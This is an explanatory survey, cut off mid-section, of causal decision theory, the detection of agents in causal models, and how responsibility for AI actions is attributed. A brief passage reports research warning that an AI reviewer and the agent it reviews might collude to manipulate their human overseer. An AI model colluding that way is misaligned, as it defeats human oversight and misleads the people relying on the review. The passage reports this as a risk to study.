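The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version in which an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted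 one-boxing.

If we condition on the choice, the million is there with probability 0.99 for a one-boxer and 0.01 for a two-boxer:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

If we intervene on the choice, it carries no information about the prediction. Let q be the probability that the million is there:

- One box: 1,000,000q
- Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

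EDT therefore recommends one box, while CDT recommends both, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

Causal decision theorists argue that the agent can't change what is already in the box. Evidential decision theorists reply that one-boxers almost always get the million and two-boxers almost never do. The two sides can agree on what a two-boxer should expect to win. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory would set q, the probability that the box contains the million, at 0.01 and expect $11,000. It still takes both boxes because it calculates that taking one would bring only $10,000.

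### Does deciding count as intervening?

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. They said the two sides disagree about whether to condition on an event, such as taking one box, or on the separate event of acting to bring it about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as saying that the dispute is about causal processes and not about "normative principles". The causal decision theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when somebody decides, and the evidential decision theorist thinks it does not.

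Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock later endorsed the proposal, in 2009 and 2016, according to Schwarz in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. Schwarz objects that the required intervention, a cause of the choice that is independent of its other causes, may not exist. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it reads the disposition imperfectly. Then the choice has no such cause. A robot could be in this position and would still have to decide.

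Even if an action has an independent cause, that cause may have nothing to do with deciding. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles could make them take one box regardless of their disposition. This is technically an intervention, but the person doesn't control it.

An agent that follows the proposal can also choose badly when it is unsure which causal model is correct, a problem that Schwarz credits to Stern. Suppose an agent considers two models equally likely. In one, an intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9, and in the other each has probability 0.1. The intervention doesn't affect the outcome in either model. But if the agent conditions on the intervention, the first model becomes 90% likely, and the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent would therefore intervene to get an outcome it knows it can't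 influence. Hitchcock considers only agents that are certain of a single causal model, so his version avoids this problem but doesn't cover agents that are unsure.

Stern's solution is to calculate the expected utility separately in each model K and weight the results by the agent's present confidence in the models, Cr(K):

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) Σ_o P(o | do(a), K) V(o),

where V(o) is the value of outcome o. The choice can then no longer serve as evidence for one model over another. Dawid's regime indicator avoids the problem in a similar way, since it has no probability distribution.

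Schwarz goes further and drops the do-operator. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use one model in which the opaque box is full and another in which it is empty. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in each model, even if we only condition on the choice. The resulting theory is close to the causal decision theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s, which did not use interventions.

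### Acts and actions

Pearl's definition of do(x) doesn't require an independent cause, since it replaces the equation for X. He argues for using it in decisions by distinguishing acts, which an observer can explain as reactions to their causes, from actions, which the person deciding has to treat as free. In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, he gives the rule that people deciding whether to perform an act should never use the evidence it provides about the motives behind it.

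The same slides contain data that show what happens to a doctor who breaks this rule:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

A doctor who conditioned on the prescription would withhold the drug from men and from women but give it to a patient whose gender was missing from the form. This doctor would take the prescription as evidence that the patient was a man, because 30 of the 40 treated patients were men. Modeling the prescription as an intervention keeps the share of men at one half. The recovery rate is then 40% with the drug and 50% without it, so the doctor should withhold it from everyone.

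Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, adds that patients who conditioned on their own behaviour would avoid doctors to reduce the chance of being seriously ill. EDT's partial answer is that patients who already know their symptoms may learn nothing more about their health from deciding to make an appointment. This answer doesn't help in Newcomb's problem if the agent can't observe what the predictor relied on.

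Causal models show how to calculate both the $990,000 and the $1,000 advantage, but calculating both doesn't determine which one an agent should act on. Pearl nonetheless holds that causal models have settled the debate. He also calls free will a "software illusion" and asks whether the distortion it produces is harmless. An evidential decision theorist could answer that the distortion costs the agent $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem.

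### Choosing a rule instead of an action

According to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact about how its body behaves, while an agent using **functional decision theory** (FDT) intervenes on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves. If a predictor works out what this function will do, changing the function also changes the prediction.

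MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories with a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for the rule that governs each variable. For Newcomb's problem, D is the decision, P is the prediction and U is the payout, while D̃ and P̃ are the rules for D and P. The graph has the paths D̃ → D → U and D̃ → P̃ → P → U. It includes the arrow D̃ → P̃ because the way the agent decides affects how the predictor predicts.

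| Theory | Operation | Effect on the prediction | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on D | The choice is evidence about it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Intervene on D | None | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| FDT | Intervene on D̃ | The rule changes it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The theories differ on which node is in the agent's intervention scope. For CDT it is D, and the influence scope contains only the payout. For FDT it is D̃, and the influence scope includes the prediction. EDT doesn't need an intervention scope, since it uses only observed probabilities.

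EDT and FDT recommend different choices if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box upon seeing it full. EDT recommends two-boxing, because observing P blocks the path through the prediction. CDT also recommends it. Agents who follow either theory usually find the second box empty, and they win $11,000 on average. If they could commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind whenever the second box was full, they would win an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

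An FDT agent acts as if it had made this commitment. It calculates E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], which leaves out what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness". As a result, an agent that sees the million and takes one box gives up a guaranteed $1,000.

FDT also uses a different notion of causation, which matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a physical causal graph, the shared source code is a common cause of the two players' rules, so changing one player's rule does not change the other's. FDT treats the copy's rule as a logical consequence of the agent's own, so it recommends cooperation.

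Either feature can occur without the other, which gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Playing against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that uses observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
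| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The graph also shows how to state such problems consistently. If the predictor with transparent boxes had to forecast the decision itself, an agent could make the forecast wrong every time by taking one box when the million was missing and both when it was there. The graph would contain a loop, because the prediction would affect the decision and also depend on it. Making the prediction depend on the agent's rule instead removes the loop.

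MacDermott and colleagues object to FDT mainly because nobody can say how an agent would learn the probabilities it needs. For EDT, an agent could learn them just by observing similar agents. For CDT, researchers could assign actions to similar agents at random, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a program gave a different output everywhere it ran, and there is no established procedure for finding that out. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it can learn from observations and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that may be badly defined.

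Predictors and exact copies are rare in human life, but other programs can inspect or duplicate an AI system's code. Suppose the company has a copy of its release agent review every release. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which one AI agent helps a human assess another. The human hopes the helper will criticise bad behaviour, but if both agents choose as though they were setting a shared rule, they may instead collude to manipulate the human.

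The choice of node also matters when testing such a system. If the company secretly makes the reviewer approve everything, the release agent keeps its old rule, but it can adapt if it knows about the change before choosing a rule. Carey and colleagues represent the secret change as an intervention on the reviewer's decision and the known change as an intervention on the reviewer's policy.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

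A program can treat its actions as evidence even if nobody chose EDT for it. Suppose the company trains a model to predict the next entry in the engineers' logs, leaving out the alarm column, and then lets it make the decisions. The model releases 76.4% of updates, as the engineers did. After each release it predicts an outage rate of 3.4%, because the engineers mostly released updates that had passed the test. In effect, it treats its own release as evidence that the test was clear. But its releases don't depend on the test result, so the true rate is 10%. Over 1,000 updates, it would predict 26 outages and cause about 76.

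Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake "self-delusion" in *Shaking the foundations*. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random and is then certain that it will find the prize, although its chance is one half.

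The delusion can also make a program repeat its mistakes. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert who plays a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the imitator pulls an arm and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as evidence, as though the expert had made it, the pull raises the probability that this arm is best from 20% to 60%. The loss then lowers it to 33%, which is still above the original 20%. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls from 20% to 8%.

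Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 rounds per run. When the imitator treated its actions as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and chose the best one in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

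A language model faces the same problem when it continues a conversation that contains its own words. People often know things they don't write down, and their words are evidence about those things. The model's own words are not such evidence, but an ordinary predictor treats both as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. Training later models on text like this will reinforce the error.

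Programmers sometimes condition a model on the outcome they want so that it produces the actions that usually came before that outcome, but this doesn't remove the delusion. If the company asked its model for log entries without an outage, the model would infer that only 74 of 974 updates (7.6%) had a defect, even though the request doesn't improve the vendor's code.

The delusion disappears if the model can see everything that linked the expert's actions to the outcome, which in the release example means the alarm. Otherwise the model has to learn from its own actions. If the company trained the model on the results of releases the model itself had made, it would learn the 10% rate. To learn how to act over several steps, it could use what Ortega and colleagues call "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts the expert's action and then takes one of its own. The expert reveals what they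 would have done, and the model uses this answer to correct its prediction.

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. Recordings aren't enough because they don't show what would have happened after an action the expert didn't take. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. Their evidence consists of mathematics and small simulations from when GPT-3 was a leading language model, so it doesn't establish how often today's language-model agents make this mistake. The argument applies most directly to models that learn only to predict recorded behaviour. An agent that also learns by trial and error sees the results of its own actions, so it has a chance to correct the mistake.

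### When a first inclination is informative

The imitating model infers something from a choice that contains no information. An agent's first inclination, however, can be informative, because it may share hidden causes with the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues define "counterfactual policies" as policies that take account of the action an agent initially intended, and propose them for agents that have their own biases and face adversaries.

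Suppose a player taking a penalty is inclined to shoot left half the time and right the other half. The goalkeeper reads the inclination from the player's run-up and dives to that side 80% of the time. The player scores exactly when the goalkeeper dives the wrong way.

| How the player chooses a side | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Follow the first inclination | 20% |
| Toss a coin | 50% |
| Do the opposite of the first inclination | 80% |

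In an experiment that assigned sides at random and recorded only shots and goals, the player would score 50% of the time on each side and so have no reason to prefer either. The better policy depends on how often a player who was about to shoot left would have scored by shooting right, which is a counterfactual. To estimate this, the player can record which side they are inclined to shoot to before each kick, then toss a coin to pick the side. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise use a special kind of randomisation to learn counterfactual policies.

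This is consistent with Pearl's rule against using an act as evidence for choosing it. The inclination comes before the action, so the player can observe it and then intervene, which in effect adds it to the player's observation scope. The policy works only while the goalkeeper responds to the inclination. A goalkeeper who learned that the player always switches sides could dive the other way, and the player's chance of scoring would fall back to 20%.

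## Where does the line between agent and environment come from?

In all the models so far, somebody has declared in advance which nodes are decisions. The release example shows why this can be hard to check. An AI agent that weighs gains against losses and a ten-line script that blocks every alarm can both follow the rule D = 1 − T, and their logs would look the same. Some researchers have tried to identify agents from experiments or data, while others argue that what counts as an agent always depends on how somebody chose to describe the system.

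### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

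The two release systems differ in the same way. If an outage cost the company 2 instead of 5, releasing everything would earn slightly more than blocking releases when the alarm sounds. An agent that learned of the change would start releasing everything, while the script would keep blocking releases when the alarm sounds.

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) may differ from its choice. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not, so the graph is D → X → U.

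If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing either the ice or the cheese reverses the best choice:

| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

The mechanised graph adds a node for the rule, or "mechanism", behind each variable. D̃ is the mouse's way of choosing, X̃ is the slipperiness p, and Ũ is the cheese's distribution q. The test then has four steps:

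1. Change one mechanism while holding the rest fixed, and see whether another responds. The mouse's rule responds to the cheese and to the ice, which gives the arrows Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃. The ice and the cheese don't respond to the mouse's rule.
2. Check whether each response survives when the variable whose mechanism changed no longer affects anything. If the mouse's position made no difference to its chance of getting cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Position therefore matters to the mouse only as a means. U has no effects to remove, so the response to the cheese survives.
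3. Check whether the response disappears when the decision no longer affects anything. If someone carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to adapt to the cheese. An arrow that passes both this check and the previous one is "terminal", and here only Ũ → D̃ does.
4. Label the variables. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so U is a utility, D is a decision and X is an ordinary variable. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

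The mouse has to know about each change before it settles on a rule. If someone moves the cheese in a single round without warning, a mouse that has learned to go right will still go right, and the experiment won't show that the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine many rounds under each setting and measure the mouse's rule after it has finished learning. The experimenter must also be able to replace every variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

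Kenton and colleagues prove that, given these powers and four further assumptions, the test recovers the correct graph, with every decision and utility assigned to the right agent. Two of the assumptions are that agents always choose optimally and that they never switch between equally good rules without a reason. Real animals and programs often violate both. The full set of experiments is most realistic for software that researchers can run in simulation as often as they like.

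### Where the test goes wrong

A thermostat isn't an agent by this test because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs that learn by trial and error. The finished policy usually fails the test because it no longer changes, but the training process that produced it passes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

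The remark about finished policies applies less well to language models, because a model can still change its decisions after training if it is told in its instructions that outages now cost less.

The test also makes mistakes when several agents interact. Suppose a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from the person's behavior. The two share a single utility, so the test assigns all their decisions to one agent. The test also misses an agent whose payoff depends on another agent's choice and not on its own, although it might influence that payoff by adopting a rule that the other agent reacts to.

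*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can express the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In a model with the same causal structure as the mouse example, their algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. The 2024 paper avoids the problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal graphs.

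Even as a thought experiment, though, the test can reveal ambiguities in a hand-drawn graph. For example, the program that recommends posts earns its reward from predicted clicks. Its causal influence diagram looks the same whether the predictions come from users' original preferences or from records of how users reacted to earlier posts. The test distinguishes the two cases because a change in how posts shift people's opinions would change the program's policy only in the second case. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to changes in other mechanisms.

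### Options instead of variables

Kenton and colleagues' test needs a list of variables to start from. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts instead with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair. If the agent takes option a and the environment is in state e, the result is the world a · e. A matrix can represent a small frame, with a row for each option and a column for each state.

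The slides for an earlier talk, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), use the example of an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

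An agent that doesn't know the weather has only the first two rows, and one that does know it has all four. Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which the agent has an umbrella. Garrabrant defines four abilities:

- The agent can **ensure** S if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- It can **prevent** S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- It can **control** S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
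- It can **observe** S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that gives the same result as a₀ in worlds inside S and the same result as a₁ in worlds outside S.

Both agents control whether they have an umbrella. The first can't observe rain, because it has no option that acts like "always" in rain and like "never" in sun. The second can observe rain and can also control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

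Control is a demanding condition. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then no longer controls anything. It can still ensure that there is either a meteor or an umbrella, but it can't prevent that outcome, because the meteor might strike. For the same reason, it can't ensure that there is an umbrella.

Garrabrant proves that no set of worlds is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one state. If an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella, it would have an option to go without one in worlds where it has one and carry one in worlds where it doesn't, which is impossible. In the matrix, an observable set must contain either all of a column or none of it. A controllable set has one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside, so it splits every column.

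The theorem implies that an agent with only one option can observe everything, since any conditional plan it could form leads to that same option, and that an agent that controls everything observes nothing. These results are less odd given that "observing" a fact here means being able to make a choice depend on it, as it does for an observation scope, rather than perceiving it.

Policy scopes agree with the theorem for a single decision, since they don't let an agent use a variable as context for setting that same variable. They seem to contradict it when an agent makes several decisions in sequence. In Lee and Bareinboim's example with two variables to set, the agent can set X₁ and then take X₁ into account when it sets X₂. A policy scope treats these as two decisions, and X₁ already has its value by the time of the second. An option in a Cartesian frame, however, can cover everything the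 agent does over a long period. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent whose options cover a whole calendar year, and which can observe only the facts that it could use at the start of the year. To represent what it learns from its own action in March, a modeller needs a second frame for the agent as it is in April, with the earlier action on the environment's side.

Cartesian frames make it easy to move the line between agent and environment. A corporation can be the agent in one frame, its sales department in another and its chief executive in a third, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. Swapping the rows and columns also produces a valid frame, in which the weather could be the agent and a person with an umbrella the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues start by assuming that the agent is free to choose, so we can use a frame to work out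 what follows from a boundary, but not to decide where the boundary should be.

### Finding an agent in ordinary data

Compagno and Zennaro want to detect agents from records alone. Their heated-room example has only four records, three with bad weather and one with good weather. The heater is on exactly when the weather is bad.

The graph doesn't predict this correlation, because the only path between the weather and the heater runs through a collider, the temperature. Either the graph is wrong or somebody is adjusting the heater.

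Compagno and Zennaro describe the second possibility with a "structural final model", two copies of the system that share the same outside factors. In the first copy, nobody intervenes, and bad weather lowers the temperature T. In the second, which produces the actual records, a rule H* = f(T) turns the heater on when T is low, so the heater becomes correlated with the weather.

This explanation depends on two strong assumptions, that the agent knows the true causal graph and that it acts much faster than outside factors change. If the weather improved after somebody felt cold but before the heater came on, the first copy would no longer show what the room would have been like without the agent.

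Whoever analyses the records also needs to be confident about the graph. A weather sensor wired to the heater would produce the same four records, and so would an ordinary thermostat, which isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. Four records are also too few to rule out coincidence. If the heater had been off on one of the four occasions at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was the occasion with good weather.

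The method can also miss agents. Compagno and Zennaro say that an unexpected correlation can reveal an intentional intervention, but that its absence can't rule one out. They prove that detection is possible in simple cases like the heater, where the agent sets one of the causes of a collider, and leave the general conditions for detection to future work. An agent that releases exactly the updates that pass the test would produce no unexpected correlation, because the release graph already has an arrow from the alarm to the decision.

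Once we know that there is an agent, experiments can show what it is trying to achieve. For example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. Someone who smokes for pleasure would stop if researchers could block the pleasure, but not if they blocked only the tar. As in the mouse test, researchers change the consequences of an action and check whether the behaviour changes.

### When a group counts as one agent

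Some AI systems learn with two components, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is. Neither component has the reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole learns to pursue reward.

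This puzzle can lead to wrong conclusions about a system's incentives. Kenton and colleagues report a concern from the AI researcher Paul Christiano about a graph in which the critic is the only agent. In that graph, the reward isn't on any path from the critic's prediction to its utility, so a test for incentives would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues' own test finds two agents. They also propose a simpler graph with a single agent whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward.

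Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why the simpler graph is legitimate. They count a group as one agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. Their definition has two parts:

- A simpler model must summarise the detailed one correctly, by the same standard as other causal abstractions, but with changes to mechanisms as the interventions.
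- In the simpler model, the variable that represents the group's choice must respond rationally to some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are.

They prove that the single-agent graph meets both conditions for the actor and critic, with the reward as the utility.

The second condition is too easy to meet on its own. If the utility is the same whatever happens, any behaviour is optimal, so even a rock qualifies. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes under some changes in the other mechanisms. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts changes its rule in response to anything. The proof assumes that the simpler model doesn't merge different inputs to the group's decision, and that every change in the simpler model matches a possible change in the detailed one.

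They also tested the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens benefit from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world's total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change:

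| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, in which people pay for the costs that their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator, in which one citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

So treating countries as agents worked well under the first two methods and was worse than useless under the third. The failure doesn't prove that a country with a random dictator can't be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's utility function, and they attribute the failure to how hard this translation was to learn. The countries' utility functions might also have worked better in a different form from the one they chose.

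Their main concern is that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Finding such an agent would not settle how to divide responsibility among its members.

### Does the answer depend on the description?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and argue that each requires such a choice:

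- **An agent has a boundary.** A person who feels their way with a stick may or may not count the stick as part of themselves. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' own statement that finding an agent in a causal model is relative to the choice of variables.
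- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **It adapts.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it doesn't, because the same input always produces the same output.

In the mouse example, the test's labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the test labels the mouse's position as a utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on the right for its own sake. If the modeller instead leaves out the mouse's choice, the test labels the position as the decision.

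One possible reply uses Kenton and colleagues' theorem that, under their assumptions, each set of variables has exactly one correct labelling. Two researchers who use the same variables and run the same experiments must therefore arrive at the same labelling. On this view, whether something is an agent depends on the choice of variables but is an objective question once they are chosen, just as a train passenger's speed has a right answer once we choose to measure it relative to the train or to the ground.

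The reply shows that agency isn't a matter of taste, but it accepts the main claim of Abel and colleagues. The two positions are close enough that Jonathan Richens co-wrote both papers. A list of variables isn't enough for the reply's test to give a single answer. Researchers must also agree on which variables are mechanisms and whether a thermostat's designers get time to respond.

Researchers still dispute how free the choice of description is. Abel and colleagues call it arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. They also suggest that researchers could choose between descriptions by how well they predict or explain behaviour. In the voting simulation, for example, describing countries as agents improved predictions under some voting methods but not under another. Kenton and colleagues add practical requirements, such as a clear way to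 measure and change each variable.

These standards rule out some descriptions but still allow more than one. An actor and a critic are two agents in a detailed model and one agent in a simpler model, and both models are correct. The better choice depends on the question. We should describe the ten-line release script alone to predict what it will do tomorrow if outages become cheaper, because the script won't adapt. A prediction of the company's releases a year from now should also include the programmers who maintain the script, since they may well change it in response.

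## When is an agent responsible for an outcome?

Once we have decided which systems to treat as agents, we can ask whether one of them is responsible for something that happened. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives three conditions that an agent must meet:

- **Control:** the agent had control over its action.
- **Causation:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Knowledge:** the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

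These conditions roughly match the intervention, influence and observation scopes. But a scope describes what an agent can do in general, while responsibility concerns a particular occasion. An outcome can be in an agent's influence scope even if something else caused it on that occasion.

Beckers sets aside the debate about free will by assuming that an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. He also sets aside responsibility that doesn't depend on causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship.

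### Causes with a backup

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Yesterday's release passes this test, because there would have been no outage if the agent had held it back.

The test fails when there is a backup cause. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an example in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have shattered it with his own rock. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

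Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, dealt with such cases by asking whether the outcome depends on the cause when we hold certain other variables fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their definition. In his version, X = x is an **actual cause** of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both happened.
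- **AC2:** For some set of variables W and some other value x′, the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

X can combine several variables, and AC3 removes the irrelevant ones. Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

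For Suzy's throw, W contains only Billy's throw. Billy did not throw, and we hold that fixed. If Suzy had not thrown either, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is an actual cause. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so a single event that passes that test is always an actual cause.

Now suppose both children throw and Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. Holding Billy's throw fixed no longer shows that Suzy's throw is a cause, because his rock would break the bottle without hers. The model needs two more variables, for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock didn't hit, because the bottle had already shattered. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is again a cause. Billy's isn't, because removing his throw while keeping other variables at their actual values never saves the bottle.

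Without the variables for hits, the model couldn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that what counts as a cause depends on the model and considers this an advantage. People who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better describes the events, as they often do in court.

Researchers still dispute how to define actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on the account in Pearl's 2000 book, and Halpern's definition is the latest of several revisions by Pearl and Halpern. One objection to Halpern's version concerns a gang leader who orders his followers to join him in shooting someone. They all obey, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. If he had decided against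 the murder, nobody would have fired, so his decision is an actual cause. If one follower had refused, the victim would still have died, so his shot alone is not a cause. The shot can't form a cause together with the leader's decision either, because that decision is sufficient by itself and AC3 excludes unnecessary parts.

### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number that measures how close the outcome came to depending on the event. They use the original Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the variables in W take values other than their actual ones. The definition prevents misuse of this by requiring that the outcome still happen under the changed values as long as X = x.

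Let k be the smallest number of other variables that we have to change before the outcome depends on X = x. The **degree of responsibility** is then

1/(k + 1),

or 0 if X = x is not a cause.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, then k = 0, and each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1, while the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. These degrees add up to 6, so they aren't shares of a total. Dividing a total among several agents requires a different method.

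The definition applies to any variable, whether or not an agent sets it. In the release example, the defect has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the outage, just as the release does. Chockler and Halpern also use this degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components is enough to keep a system working, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two.

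We therefore need two restrictions to apply the number to an agent. X must be in the agent's intervention scope, and the alternative x′ must be something the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build this into their models with an action variable, whose values are the actions available to the agent. Suppose the company's software doesn't let the AI agent hold back updates marked "urgent". If an urgent update causes an outage, the release is still a cause, but the agent isn't responsible because it had no alternative.

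### Adding what the agent could see

Suppose that the company adds a human reviewer, and that an update now goes out only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer approves it. Let D = 1 mean that the agent proposes the release and A = 1 that the reviewer approves. The equation for an outage becomes

F = L × D × A.

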